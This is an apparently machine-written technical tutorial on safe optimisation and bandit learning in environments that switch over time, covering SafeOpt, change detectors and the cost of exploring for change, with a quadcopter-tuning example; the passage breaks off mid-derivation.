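# Exploring to Detect a Change versus Exploiting the Current Safe Optimum in Non-Stationary Safe Optimisation

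## Safe optimisation when the environment can switch

Safe optimisation is the search for a system's best setting by trial, with a limit on the harm that the trials may do. Researchers have used it to tune robots and have tested it on records of spinal-cord stimulation and film ratings. Most methods assume that the system stays the same during the search, but real systems often change as parts wear, tasks change or users' tastes shift. If a change can come without warning, the learner has to use some of its trials to check whether its earlier results still hold. Those trials reduce performance, because they often test settings that look inferior, and they can themselves be unsafe.

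### A quadcopter whose dynamics may change

The flight controller of a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, compares the drone's position with its target position and turns the error into motor commands. How strongly it reacts depends on a few numbers called gains. The drone lags behind its path when the gains are low, and overshoots when they are high, which may lead it to oscillate until it crashes. Engineers often tune gains by hand on the real machine because the best values depend on details that no model captures well.

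In *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023) used an algorithm to tune four gains of a small quadcopter, the Crazyflie 2.1. Each trial was one flight around a fixed course, such as a figure eight, and gave one noisy score based on how close the drone came to a series of waypoints. Each gain could lie anywhere between 0 and 10, a range that includes many unstable combinations. The search started from the drone's firmware settings, which served as the baseline (backup) option because they are safe, though seldom the best.

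Partway through the series of flights, the researchers made a change without informing the algorithm, which received only the scores. In one experiment, they added climbs and descents to the figure eight. In another, they rescaled the inner controller that governs the drone's tilt, which has the same effect as giving that controller the wrong moment of inertia for the drone.

### Bandit feedback, regret and change-points

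Problems of this shape are bandit problems, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In each round $t$ the learner chooses an option $x_t$ and observes

$$y_t = f_t(x_t) + \text{noise},$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the mean reward of option $x$ in that round. It observes nothing about the options it did not choose, and this restriction is what the term bandit feedback refers to. A flight with one set of gains gives no direct measurement of how the drone would have flown with another.

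The subscript on $f_t$ allows the rewards to change over time. In a piecewise-stationary environment, $f_t$ stays constant except at change-points (switches), whose number and timing the learner does not know. The change gap Δ is how much an option's mean shifts at a change-point. A switch need not affect every option. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) requires only that at least one option's mean changes. Other work models slow drift instead of abrupt switches, and the methods for the two only partly overlap.

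The usual yardstick for a bandit learner is regret, the reward it lost against some benchmark. In a fixed environment the benchmark is the single best option in hindsight. That is too lenient when the best option changes, so work on changing environments uses dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best option of each round:

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_{x} f_t(x) - f_t(x_t)\Big)\right].$$

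Suppose option A pays 0.6 on average throughout 1,000 rounds, while option B pays 0.4 for the first 500 and 0.9 afterwards. A learner that always plays A earns 600. The best fixed choice, B, earns 650, so the learner's ordinary regret is 50. Switching from A to B after round 500 earns 750, so its dynamic regret is 150. Ordinary regret therefore captures only a third of the loss from missing the switch. Under a safety limit, dynamic regret compares the learner with the best option that is truly safe in each round $t$, since a learner should not be penalised for declining a dangerous option.

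One way to cope with switches is to run a change detector, a statistical test that raises an alarm when recent observations differ too much from earlier ones. After an alarm the learner can restart, which means discarding its old data and learning afresh. Two kinds of error matter. A false alarm is an alarm when nothing has changed, and it throws away good data. The detection delay is the number of rounds between a change-point and the alarm, during which the learner acts on stale knowledge. Huang and colleagues state both requirements as probabilities. If $\tau$ is the time of the alarm and $T$ the length of the run, then

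$$P(\tau \le T \mid \text{no change}) \le \delta_F, \qquad P(\tau \ge \nu + d \mid \text{change at } \nu) \le \delta_D.$$

The detector's latency is the smallest $d$ that satisfies the condition on the right, and the detection delay exceeds it only with small probability. A stricter alarm threshold lowers the risk of false alarms but lengthens the delay. The detector also needs observations from before the change to compare with the new ones.

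For that reason, nearly all guarantees in this area assume some minimum time between switches. Control engineers call this the minimum dwell time, a term Holzapfel and colleagues also use for the quadcopter. For bandits, Huang and colleagues require every stretch between change-points to last long enough for the learner to detect the previous switch and then collect a fresh reference sample. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to many more kinds of bandit problem, but its guarantee still holds only for changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart. This is less restrictive than it may seem, because no learner would have time to use what it found out if the environment switched every few rounds.

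### Two kinds of safety limit

"Safe" refers to two different requirements in this literature, with very different consequences for a learner that needs to test doubtful options.

A per-trial limit applies to every round separately. Write $g_t(x)$ for the safety value of option $x$ in round $t$, for example the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle during the flight. The limit is

$$g_t(x_t) \ge h \quad \text{for every round } t,$$

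where $h$ is a fixed threshold. In the paper that introduced the SafeOpt algorithm, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, used the reward itself as the safety value, so that no trial might perform too badly. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, separated the two, because a controller with high gains can track its path well on average and still overshoot or demand more than the motors can give.

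Since the learner does not know $g_t$, it can meet the limit only with high probability. SafeOpt guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no trial in any round breaks the limit. The "stagewise" constraint in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) requires only that each round, considered separately, be safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta$ fixed at 0.01, this allows about ten violations in 1,000 rounds, a weakness that *Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2023) points out.

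A cumulative limit applies to the running total. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, motivate it with a company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. With $x_0$ for the baseline option, the requirement is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} f_s(x_s) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{t} f_s(x_0) \quad \text{for every round } t.$$

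The risk allowance α is the fraction of the baseline's cumulative reward that the learner may give up while exploring, and for the company it is 0.1. The left side minus the right side is the remaining margin. The true means are unknown, so the learner uses a cautious estimate of this margin as its safety budget.

Suppose the baseline yields a reward of 0.5 per round and α is 0.1. The requirement grows by 0.45 per round, so each round on the baseline adds 0.05 to the margin. Trying an option that yields 0.2 subtracts 0.25, so five baseline rounds add enough margin for one such trial. *Safety Aware Changepoint Detection for Piecewise i.i.d. Bandits* (Mukherjee, 2022) extends this requirement to environments with change-points, where the baseline's mean may also jump. The learner then has to meet a requirement whose growth rate can change.

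An algorithm can satisfy the cumulative limit and violate the per-trial one, because good rounds can offset a very bad round. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) explains that under a cumulative limit the learner's options depend on its reward so far, while under a per-trial limit past success does not permit a riskier action. The choice of limit depends on the kind of harm. A cumulative limit suits lost revenue, which later gains can make up for. The quadcopter needs a per-trial limit because fifty smooth flights do not compensate for a crash.

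### Gaussian-process confidence bounds

When every trial must be safe, the learner has to judge an option's safety before trying it, even though it can measure safety only by trying. It can do this by assuming smoothness: if similar controller gains produce similar flights, a good result at one setting is evidence about nearby settings.

SafeOpt expresses this assumption with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. A kernel, chosen in advance, fixes how strongly the values at two settings correlate, depending on how far apart they lie. Given the scores so far, the model supplies two numbers for every setting $x$, tried or untried: a prediction $\mu_t(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$ that measures how uncertain the prediction is. Near settings with many trials the uncertainty is small, and it grows with distance from them. The learner turns the two numbers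 into a lower and an upper bound,

$$\ell_t(x) = \mu_t(x) - \beta\,\sigma_t(x), \qquad u_t(x) = \mu_t(x) + \beta\,\sigma_t(x),$$

with a factor β large enough for the true value to lie between them with high probability. Take a limit of 0 and β = 2. A setting with prediction 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 has a lower bound of 0.1 and passes. One with prediction 0.7 and standard deviation 0.4 looks better, but its lower bound is −0.1 and it fails.

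Safety with high probability is guaranteed only if β is large enough, and how large it must be depends on how complicated the unknown function is, as measured by its norm in the function space associated with the kernel. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently cannot derive a bound on this norm from what they normally know about a system. Most implementations set β to a constant, usually 2, and thereby lose the theoretical guarantee. In numerical experiments, Fiedler and colleagues found that such shortcuts can lead to safety violations even when the environment does not change.

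With the kernel settings held constant, $\sigma_t(x)$ depends on where the trials took place and on the noise level, but not on the scores. This does no harm in a fixed environment. But if the environment switches after a setting has been flown twenty times, the setting's interval stays narrow even if the next scores contradict the first twenty.

### SafeOpt step by step

SafeOpt starts from a seed set $S_0$ of settings already known to be safe, such as the firmware gains. Each round then follows the same steps, which are simplest to write when the reward is also the safety value.

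1. **Update the bounds.** The algorithm recomputes the interval for each setting and intersects it with all the earlier intervals for that setting. As a result the lower bounds can only rise and the upper bounds can only fall.

2. **Compute the safe set.** Let $L$ be a known limit on how fast the function can change per unit of distance $d$. A setting $x'$ enters the safe set if some setting $x$ already in it satisfies $\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$. With a lower bound of 1.0 at $x$, a threshold of 0.4 and $L = 2$, every setting within a distance of 0.3 qualifies. A common practical variant drops $L$ and admits every setting with $\ell_t(x) \ge h$.

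3. **Find the maximisers.** These are the safe settings that could still turn out to be the best, namely those whose upper bound reaches at least the highest lower bound in the safe set. If that highest lower bound is 0.6, a setting with the interval 0.2 to 0.7 stays in contention and one with 0.3 to 0.5 drops out.

4. **Find the expanders.** These are the safe settings whose trial might enlarge the safe set. For each one the algorithm supposes that the true value equals the upper bound and counts how many new settings would then qualify as safe. Any count above zero makes the setting an expander.

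5. **Choose and try.** Among all maximisers and expanders the algorithm picks the setting with the widest interval, $u_t(x) - \ell_t(x)$, runs the trial and adds the result to its data.

At any time, the algorithm can also report its estimate of the safe optimum, which is the safe setting with the highest lower bound on reward.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used this procedure to tune two gains of a quadcopter over 30 trials, none of which broke the limit. Each trial was a five-second flight in which the drone had to move one metre. The first trials clustered around the initial gains, later ones were more widely spaced to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones refined the best region.

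SafeOpt samples expanders because enlarging the safe set can reveal better settings, though it can also mean accepting poor rewards for a while. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always picks the safe setting with the highest upper bound. On average, the simpler rule ended further from the best reachable value because it sometimes ignored unpromising settings at the edge of the safe set and so never found the better region beyond them.

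Sui and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, SafeOpt never makes an unsafe trial and, after a finite number of rounds, finds a setting close to the best one it can reach by safe steps from the seed set. It cannot reach a better setting on the far side of an unsafe region. The theorem does not bound the reward lost during the search, which dynamic regret measures.

### The assumption that a switch breaks

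All of this assumes that a setting that was once safe stays safe. In SafeOpt, the intersection of intervals in step 1 lets the safe set grow but never shrink. Once several good flights have raised the lower bound for some gains, no later flight can lower it. This is sound while the function stays fixed, because earlier evidence about it remains valid. Recent work still builds on this assumption. The algorithm in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) intersects its intervals to keep the safe set from shrinking, and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) organises its search around the same three sets.

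After a switch, the certificates are out of date. Gains that worked well under the old dynamics may now be unstable, but SafeOpt will keep choosing among them. Holzapfel and colleagues recorded such crashes both in simulation and on real drones. The practical variant without the intersection lets the safe set shrink, but the old scores stay in its data and support the old predictions until enough new scores outweigh them. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, warn that carrying a safe set from one round to the next may lead to unsafe decisions, and they let theirs shrink over time.

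A learner that relies on trial results alone can detect a switch only from a trial made after it, and that trial may already be unsafe. Holzapfel and colleagues therefore call guaranteeing safety in advance under arbitrary changes "an ill-posed problem". They instead assume that the gains in use when the switch happens keep the drone at least marginally stable, and that the backup gains are safe whatever the dynamics become.

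A learner in a switching environment has three aims on each trial: to earn reward, to enlarge the safe set, and to check whether the environment has changed. SafeOpt tries maximisers to earn reward and expanders to enlarge the safe set. It has no set of settings to retest just because their old results may be out of date, and its preference for wide confidence intervals tends to steer it away from the settings it has tried most. The subject here is what a learner gives up by checking for change, and how a safety limit affects that loss.

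## Why exploiting the best option can hide a switch

For example, a learner might choose between two options for 10,000 rounds. Option A gives an average reward of 0.60 throughout, while option B averages 0.50 for the first 5,000 rounds and 0.80 for the last 5,000. If the learner has settled on A, it keeps averaging 0.60 after the switch, and those rewards contain no evidence that B is now better. If it never finds out, it misses an average of 0.20 in each of the last 5,000 rounds, or 1,000 in total.

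B's rise is a hidden switch because it affects only an option that the learner is not using. A switch is visible when it changes the option in use, since the learner then collects evidence of it in every round. A learner that played B every other round would see the same rise, so whether a switch is hidden depends on the learner's behaviour as well as on the environment. Some hidden switches are harmless. If B had fallen from 0.50 to 0.30, a learner playing A would have lost nothing by missing it.

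### How rarely a good learner tries an inferior option

In a fixed environment, the regret of a good bandit algorithm grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. A standard example is UCB-1, named after the upper confidence bounds it uses. For rewards between 0 and 1, a common version computes an index for each option $x$,

$$\hat\mu_t(x) + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{2N_t(x)}},$$

and plays the option with the highest index. Here $\hat\mu_t(x)$ is the average reward of the option so far and $N_t(x)$ is the number of times the learner has tried it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks with every trial of the option and grows slowly while the learner neglects it, so even an inferior option gets a trial now and then.

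These trials soon become rare. In the example, the learner has played A about 4,750 times by round 5,000, which puts A's index near 0.63. B's index matches that when its bonus is 0.13, after about 250 trials, and further trials of B come roughly once every 60 rounds. If B's average reward had been only 0.10 at first, B would have had about 15 trials by then, and the next ones would be some 2,000 rounds apart. The worse an option looked before the switch, the longer its improvement can go unseen. Elimination algorithms, another standard family, permanently drop an option once the data show it to be inferior, so they would lose the full 1,000.

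Over 10,000 rounds, though, a logarithmic number of trials can still be enough to detect a large improvement. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, simulated three options over that many rounds. One option gave a reward of 0.5 and was the best except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when the reward from a second option rose from 0.4 to 0.9. UCB-1 detected the rise very quickly because its confidence interval for the second option was still wide.

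### The Garivier–Moulines lower bound

Garivier and Moulines proved that no algorithm can combine logarithmic regret in a fixed environment with a quick response to every switch.

Their proof compares an unchanged environment with altered versions of it. They divide the run into windows of equal length, choose one at random, and make an inferior option the best one during that window only. This creates at most two change-points. Three quantities describe the problem:

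- $s$, the option's shortfall from the best option before the improvement;
- $a$, its advantage over that option during the improvement;
- $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its old and new reward distributions, which measures how much evidence one trial gives for telling them apart.

If each of B's rewards is 0 or 1, the running example has $s = 0.10$, $a = 0.20$ and $D \approx 0.22$.

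1. Only trials of the improved option inside the window can show that anything has changed. All other rewards have the same distribution in both environments.
2. Let $N$ be the expected number of trials of this option in the unchanged environment. A window of $w$ rounds contains $Nw/T$ of them on average, and they supply evidence of about $DNw/T$.
3. While this amount stays well below 1, the learner cannot reliably tell the environments apart. It goes on much as it would have done without the change, and loses $a$ in most rounds of the window.
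4. The proof therefore sets $w$ in proportion to $T/(DN)$, so the window is long but still easy to miss. The loss is then proportional to $aT/(DN)$.
5. In the unchanged environment each trial of the option costs $s$, so $N$ is at most the regret there divided by $s$. A learner with low regret must have a small $N$, and a small $N$ makes the loss in step 4 large.

Write $\mathbb{E}[R_T]$ for the expected regret in the unchanged environment and $\mathbb{E}^*[R_T]$ for the expected regret when the window's position is random. The theorem states that, for any policy and any horizon $T$ with $64/(9D) \le N \le T/(4D)$,

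$$\mathbb{E}^*[R_T] \;\ge\; c\,\frac{T}{\mathbb{E}[R_T]}, \qquad c = \frac{32}{27}\cdot\frac{a\,s}{D}.$$

The published version, *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems* (2011), has 2/3 in place of 32/27. The algebra in each version supports a somewhat smaller factor than the one in that version's theorem, but this does not affect how the bound grows with $T$.

The square-root law follows in one step. The theorem puts the product of the two regrets at $cT$ or more. If both were below $\sqrt{cT}$, their product would be below $cT$, which is a contradiction. Hence

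$$\max\{\mathbb{E}[R_T],\ \mathbb{E}^*[R_T]\} \;\ge\; \sqrt{cT}.$$

Garivier and Moulines state this for every policy and every horizon, and treat values of $N$ outside the theorem's range separately. UCB-1's trials of an inferior option grow as $\log T$, so by the theorem its regret is at least of order $T/\log T$ in some environment with two change-points.

To estimate the trade-off roughly in the running example, suppose that a learner spreads its trials of B evenly over the run and recognises the rise after collecting one unit of evidence, which takes $1/D \approx 4.5$ trials. This number is optimistic, since a detector that rarely raises false alarms needs several times as many.

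| Trials of B in 10,000 rounds | Cost if B never improves | Rounds needed to notice the rise | Reward lost in those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 900 | 180 |
| 300 | 30 | 150 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 45 | 9 |

In every row the product of the two losses is about 900, which is the theorem's $asT/D$ without the numerical factor. More trials of B reduce one loss but increase the other. Quadrupling the horizon would quadruple the product and change the best balance from 30 and 30 to 60 and 60, so the loss grows with the square root of the horizon.

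The bound describes how regret grows with $T$ and is a weak forecast for a single run. With the 2011 constant, $\sqrt{cT}$ is about 24 here, far below the 1,000 that a learner loses by never noticing the switch. The theorem shows that no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret across all such environments.

A square-root bound also exists for fixed environments, but for a different reason. In the worst case there, two options have means that differ by only about $1/\sqrt{T}$, so telling them apart takes most of the run. In the switching problem, the differences can stay large. A and B are easy to rank at any given moment, and the difficulty comes entirely from the possibility that the ranking has changed.

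More switches make the problem harder. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) puts the best possible worst-case regret with $K$ options and $C$ change-points at order $\sqrt{KCT}$. Huang and colleagues have since improved the lower bounds for environments where only some options change. Besson and colleagues conclude that a learner should try every option regularly, even one that clearly underperforms, and most change-detection bandits do so through forced exploration.

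### Switches that exploitation reveals

Suppose instead that A, the option in use, falls from 0.60 to 0.40 at round 5,000. The learner plays A in nearly every round, so after 100 rounds it has about 100 new observations. Their average has a standard error of about 0.05, and the drop is four times as large. The learner can detect this switch from rewards it was collecting anyway, which is passive detection. (Besson and colleagues use "passively adaptive" for something else, namely algorithms that forget old data at a fixed rate.)

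Passive detection still requires a change detector. In Garivier and Moulines's simulation, the option that had risen to 0.9 fell back to 0.4 at round 5,000. UCB-1 had responded quickly to the rise, but it took a very long time to return to the best option after the drop. Although it was playing the option that had changed, it averaged the new rewards with the old ones. After 2,000 rewards averaging 0.9, an option can average 0.4 over its next 3,000 plays and still have an overall average of 0.6. A change detector would find such a drop much sooner.

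An alarm on A does not show whether B has changed too. A change-point can be global, shifting every option's mean at once, for instance because of an outside event, or local, affecting only some of the options. After a global change, the old data on B are misleading, but after a local one they may still be valid, and a learner that discards them has to collect them again. Besson and colleagues tested one version of their algorithm that resets only the option with the alarm and another that resets every option. Both were competitive with the leading algorithms in simulations, although the proven guarantee is slightly stronger for the full reset.

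Passive detection is enough if no option can ever improve, as in problems called rotting bandits. The best option can then lose its place only by declining, and a learner playing it will see the decline. Besson and colleagues cite an algorithm for this case that reaches logarithmic regret without forced exploration.

### When all options change together

Mukherjee and Maillard (2019), in *Distribution-dependent and Time-uniform Bounds for Piecewise i.i.d Bandits*, assume that every change-point is global. One of their examples is treating a resistant bacterium or virus, whose response to all available drugs may change at the same time. They argue that extra trials only to check for change would be extremely risky in medicine, and propose relying on the results of ordinary treatment.

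The UCBL-CPD algorithm chooses options much as UCB-1 does. After each round, it splits each option's history since the last restart into an earlier and a later part, in every possible way, and computes a confidence interval for the mean of each part. If the two intervals do not overlap for at least one split of any option's history, it raises an alarm and restarts on all options. A second algorithm, ImpCPD, runs a similar test only at the end of phases of increasing length, which cuts the number of calls to the test from order $KT$ to order $K\log T$.

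Suppose that, in the running example, A falls to 0.40 at the same moment as B rises to 0.80. With the published intervals, A's rewards would trigger an alarm a little over 200 rounds later. The learner would then try both options afresh and find B. It would lose about 85 in reward through the delay, compared with 2,000 if it stayed with A to the end. The learner would not need to try B to detect the switch, because A's fall would suggest that B might have changed too.

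For each change-point, the regret bound of UCBL-CPD includes the regret from finding the best option again and the regret from the detection delay. Both grow as $\log t$ and are larger when the relevant gaps are small. The guarantee requires the usual minimum time between change-points, and any change-point too small to detect must have detectable ones on either side. Undetectable changes add a term proportional to $t$, so the bound is logarithmic only when that term is absent or negligible.

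Mukherjee and Maillard tested both algorithms on three options over 4,000 rounds with three change-points. The algorithms detected the first two change-points with a short delay and took longer to detect the third, where the change was small. They had lower regret than every competing algorithm except those given the exact change-points in advance.

None of this contradicts the lower bound, because the altered environments in its proof change only one option. In the original running example, A keeps paying 0.60, so a learner that relies on A to reveal a global change will not detect the switch. Besson and colleagues conclude more generally that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on some instances cannot have the best worst-case rate over all piecewise-stationary problems. Doing without forced exploration therefore means relying on an assumption about how the environment changes.

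### Self-tuning regulation

A control problem offers another way out. In self-tuning regulation, a controller tries to keep a system's output as close to zero as possible without knowing the system's coefficients. Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation*, let those coefficients change at unknown times. Their model can be written as

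$$y_{t+1} = b\,(u_t - \lambda^\top \psi_t) + w_{t+1},$$

where $y$ is the output, $u$ the control input, $\psi$ a list of recent outputs and inputs, and $w$ a random disturbance. The ideal input $u_t = \lambda^\top\psi_t$ cancels everything predictable and leaves only the disturbance. The output's average square, its power, then equals the disturbance variance $\sigma_w^2$. A change in the system that makes the old $\lambda$ wrong leaves a predictable part uncancelled, and the power rises.

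The algorithm, PIECE-CD, estimates the system by applying random inputs for a limited number of rounds, then switches to control. During control, it stores a squared output at regular intervals and averages the most recent ones. It raises an alarm when the average reaches the variance $\sigma_w^2$ plus half the smallest increase in power that a change can cause. If the variance is 1 and every change adds at least 0.5, the alarm level is 1.25. The algorithm explores only in one block at the start and one after each alarm.

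Madhusudanarao and Singh measure regret as the total predictable output energy that the controller fails to cancel. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is of order

$$(C+1)\,\log\frac{T+1}{\delta}$$

for $C$ changes. The result holds for a restricted class of changes and systems:

- Each change must raise the output power under the old controller by at least a fixed, known amount. An extended version of the detector also covers changes that make the system unstable under the old controller, provided they produce enough extra energy within a fixed number of steps.
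- Changes must be far enough apart, as in the bandit guarantees.
- The system must belong to a known family that is stable without control, and the limits on the input must leave room for the ideal action.
- The disturbances must be independent and bounded, with known variance.

Arbitrarily weak changes fall outside the guarantee, and so do changes that leave the ideal $\lambda$ as it was.

The control problem differs from a bandit problem in an important way because its best achievable result is known. No controller can bring the average power below $\sigma_w^2$, so an output at that level rules out a better alternative. A reward of 0.60 from option A does not, because the learner does not know the best option's current reward. Similarly, when tuning a quadcopter by trial, a steady flight score shows that the current gains work as well as before, but not whether other gains now work better.

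### Switches that a learner can afford to miss

So far, every missed switch has counted as a failure, but some switches are too small or too brief to matter. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Suk, 2024) studies when this happens, using the idea of a "safe arm". This is an option whose total dynamic regret stays below roughly $\sqrt{Kn}$ on every interval of $n$ rounds, so it is never much worse than the best option for long. The definition does not involve safety limits. A setting that crashes the drone could meet it if rewards ignored crashes, and a cautious baseline that respects every limit could fail it if its rewards were too low.

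With two options, A remains a safe arm in this sense while $0.20\,n < \sqrt{2n}$, that is, if B's rise to 0.80 lasts fewer than 50 rounds. If the rise lasts 5,000 rounds, A remains safe only if B rises no higher than 0.62. In the example, A loses 1,000 over the second half of the run, against a permitted 100, and B has already lost 500 over the first half, so neither option is a safe arm. The hard environments used to prove the lower bound have no safe arm either, so Suk's results are consistent with that bound.

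If an environment does have a safe arm, an elimination algorithm that never returns to discarded options is good enough. Suk proved that its regret is, up to constant factors, no worse than a standard benchmark for a learner that knows every change-point and restarts there, which is

$$\sum_{\text{stationary periods}}\ \sum_{\text{inferior options}} \frac{\log T}{\text{shortfall}}.$$

The regret can also be much lower than this. The benchmark grows with the number of change-points even when none of them matters. Suk's bound depends only on how far the remaining options fall short of the best one, and in the worst case it is of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$.

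Suk mainly studies environments in which the options' shortfalls vary smoothly over time. His test guarantees a safe arm in these environments if the shortfalls and their rates of change, with time rescaled to run from 0 to 1, never exceed $\sqrt{K/T}$. Above that threshold, safe arms are no longer guaranteed, and the worst-case regret is at least of order $\sqrt{KT}$. The test is strict. With two options and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is 0.014, so the example fails because B starts out 0.10 below A. A would still be a safe arm if it stayed the best option throughout, but the learner would have to know that it does, and while it plays only A it collects no evidence about whether A is still best.

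## How much to explore for change

In the running example, a learner that relies on forced trials to notice B's rise from 0.50 to 0.80 has to choose an exploration rate γ, the fraction of rounds it uses for forced trials. The best rate depends partly on how many trials the detector needs before it can raise an alarm.

### Learner, detector and schedule

Most detect-and-restart methods follow a design that Liu, Lee and Shroff (2018) laid out in *A Change-Detection Based Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. The design combines a stationary learner (a bandit algorithm for fixed environments, such as UCB-1) with a change detector for each of the K options and a schedule of forced trials. The forced trials supply data on options the learner rarely chooses.

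Liu and colleagues made the forced trials random in their own algorithm, CUSUM-UCB. With probability γ, the learner picks an option uniformly at random instead of following UCB. M-UCB, from Cao, Wen and colleagues' *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018), uses a fixed cycle of about K/γ rounds. The learner tries every option once at the start of the cycle and follows UCB for the rest. With two options and γ = 0.2, each cycle has one forced trial of A, one of B and eight ordinary rounds. GLR-klUCB, from Besson and colleagues, and most later methods use the same kind of cycle.

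Methods also differ in which data the learner and the change detectors may use. In GLR-klUCB, both use all rewards. Huang and colleagues withhold the forced trials from the learner, but the detectors may still use the learner's ordinary trials. Withholding the forced trials wastes some information but makes the mathematics much simpler, because between restarts the learner behaves exactly as it would in a fixed environment and its known regret bound still applies. This lets them combine any suitable bandit algorithm with any suitable detector without a new proof for each pair.

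A restart is wasteful if the best option is still the best. *Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) describes an optional check that compares average rewards around an alarm and skips the restart if the best option seems not to have changed. The regret bound then depends on how often the best option changes rather than on the total number of switches, but it requires assuming that the smallest gap between the best option and the others is known. Huang and colleagues chose to restart after every alarm, arguing that finding the best option after a change is about as hard as learning the new environment from scratch.

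### The likelihood-ratio test on one option's history

GLR-klUCB takes its name from the generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test. For each option, the test compares two explanations of the rewards since the last restart: either the mean was the same throughout, or it had one value up to some point and another value afterwards. For rewards between 0 and 1, Besson and colleagues measure the distance between two means $x$ and $y$ by

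$$\mathrm{kl}(x,y) = x\ln\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for rewards that are either 0 or 1. If the option has $n$ rewards, and $\hat\mu_{i:j}$ is the average of the $i$-th to the $j$-th, the test statistic is

$$\mathrm{GLR}(n) = \max_{1\le s<n}\Big[\, s\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:s},\hat\mu_{1:n}) + (n-s)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{s+1:n},\hat\mu_{1:n}) \Big].$$

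The statistic is large when some split of the history gives two averages that both lie far from the overall average. The detector raises an alarm when the statistic reaches a threshold that depends on $n$ and on δ, the permitted probability of a false alarm. Besson and colleagues proved that one such threshold keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below δ. That threshold was too cautious in simulations, so they recommend $\ln(n^{3/2}/\delta)$ in practice.

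Take γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01 in the running example. By the switch at round 5,000, B has had 500 forced trials with an average of 0.50. After 40 more, with an average of 0.80, B's overall average is 0.522. Splitting the history at the switch gives

$$500\,\mathrm{kl}(0.50,\,0.522) + 40\,\mathrm{kl}(0.80,\,0.522) \approx 0.5 + 6.7 = 7.2,$$

and the threshold is 14.0, so there is no alarm yet. The statistic catches up with the threshold after about 85 trials, when both are near 14.2. The detector does not have to know in advance when B might change, by how much or in which direction.

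A simpler formula shows what drives this number. If an option has $s$ rewards from before the switch and $m$ from after it, the statistic is roughly

$$2\Delta^2\,\frac{s\,m}{s+m}.$$

With a long history, $s$ is much larger than $m$ and the statistic grows by about $2\Delta^2$ per new trial. Halving the change gap therefore quadruples the number of new trials needed. With a short history, new trials alone are not enough. If B had only 50 trials before the switch, the statistic would stay below about 9, and so below the threshold, however many trials followed.

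The test's main drawback is the computation it needs, because it reconsiders every possible split whenever a reward arrives. In experiments, Huang and colleagues ran the test only every ten rounds and considered only every fifth split. Besson and colleagues found that such shortcuts hardly affect the regret.

### CUSUM and the two-window comparison

The detector in CUSUM-UCB is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which is cheaper because it stores only a reference average and two running sums. Liu and colleagues compute the reference average $\hat u$ from an option's first trials after a restart. For each later reward $y$, they update

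$$g^+ \leftarrow \max(0,\; g^+ + y - \hat u - \varepsilon), \qquad g^- \leftarrow \max(0,\; g^- + \hat u - y - \varepsilon),$$

and raise an alarm when either sum reaches a threshold. The first sum responds to rises and the second to falls. The allowance ε keeps both near zero while nothing changes.

With $\hat u = 0.50$ and ε = 0.10, the first sum tends to fall by 0.10 per trial of B before the switch. After the switch it tends to rise by 0.20 per trial, so it takes about 50 trials of B to reach a threshold of 10. The method's weakness is that the user has to choose ε in advance. Liu and colleagues assume that ε is known and that every change is at least 3ε. B's rise of 0.30 only just meets this condition. They also published a regret bound for CUSUM-UCB, but Besson and colleagues later reported mistakes in its proof.

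M-UCB has a still simpler test. It takes the last $w$ rewards of an option, adds up the older half and the newer half separately, and raises an alarm if the two sums differ by more than a threshold. The window $w$ has to be long enough to detect the smallest change that matters. For a change gap of 0.3 in the running example, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a window of about 2,600 rewards, and B would need about 530 trials after the switch before the expected difference between the two sums reached the threshold. The formula is very cautious because it has to control the error probabilities in the proof. In their experiments, Cao and colleagues set the window to 800.

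### The price of forced exploration

Consider a run of $T$ rounds with $K$ options and $N$ switches. Let $n$ be the number of trials of the changed option that the detector needs after a switch, $g$ the average loss in a forced round, and $h$ the loss per round while the switch is undetected.

1. Forced trials take up $\gamma T$ rounds, so they cost about $\gamma T g$.
2. Each option gets one forced trial every $K/\gamma$ rounds. Collecting $n$ trials therefore takes about $Kn/\gamma$ rounds.
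3. Each of those rounds costs $h$, and there are $N$ switches, so the delays cost about $N(Kn/\gamma)h$.

The total is

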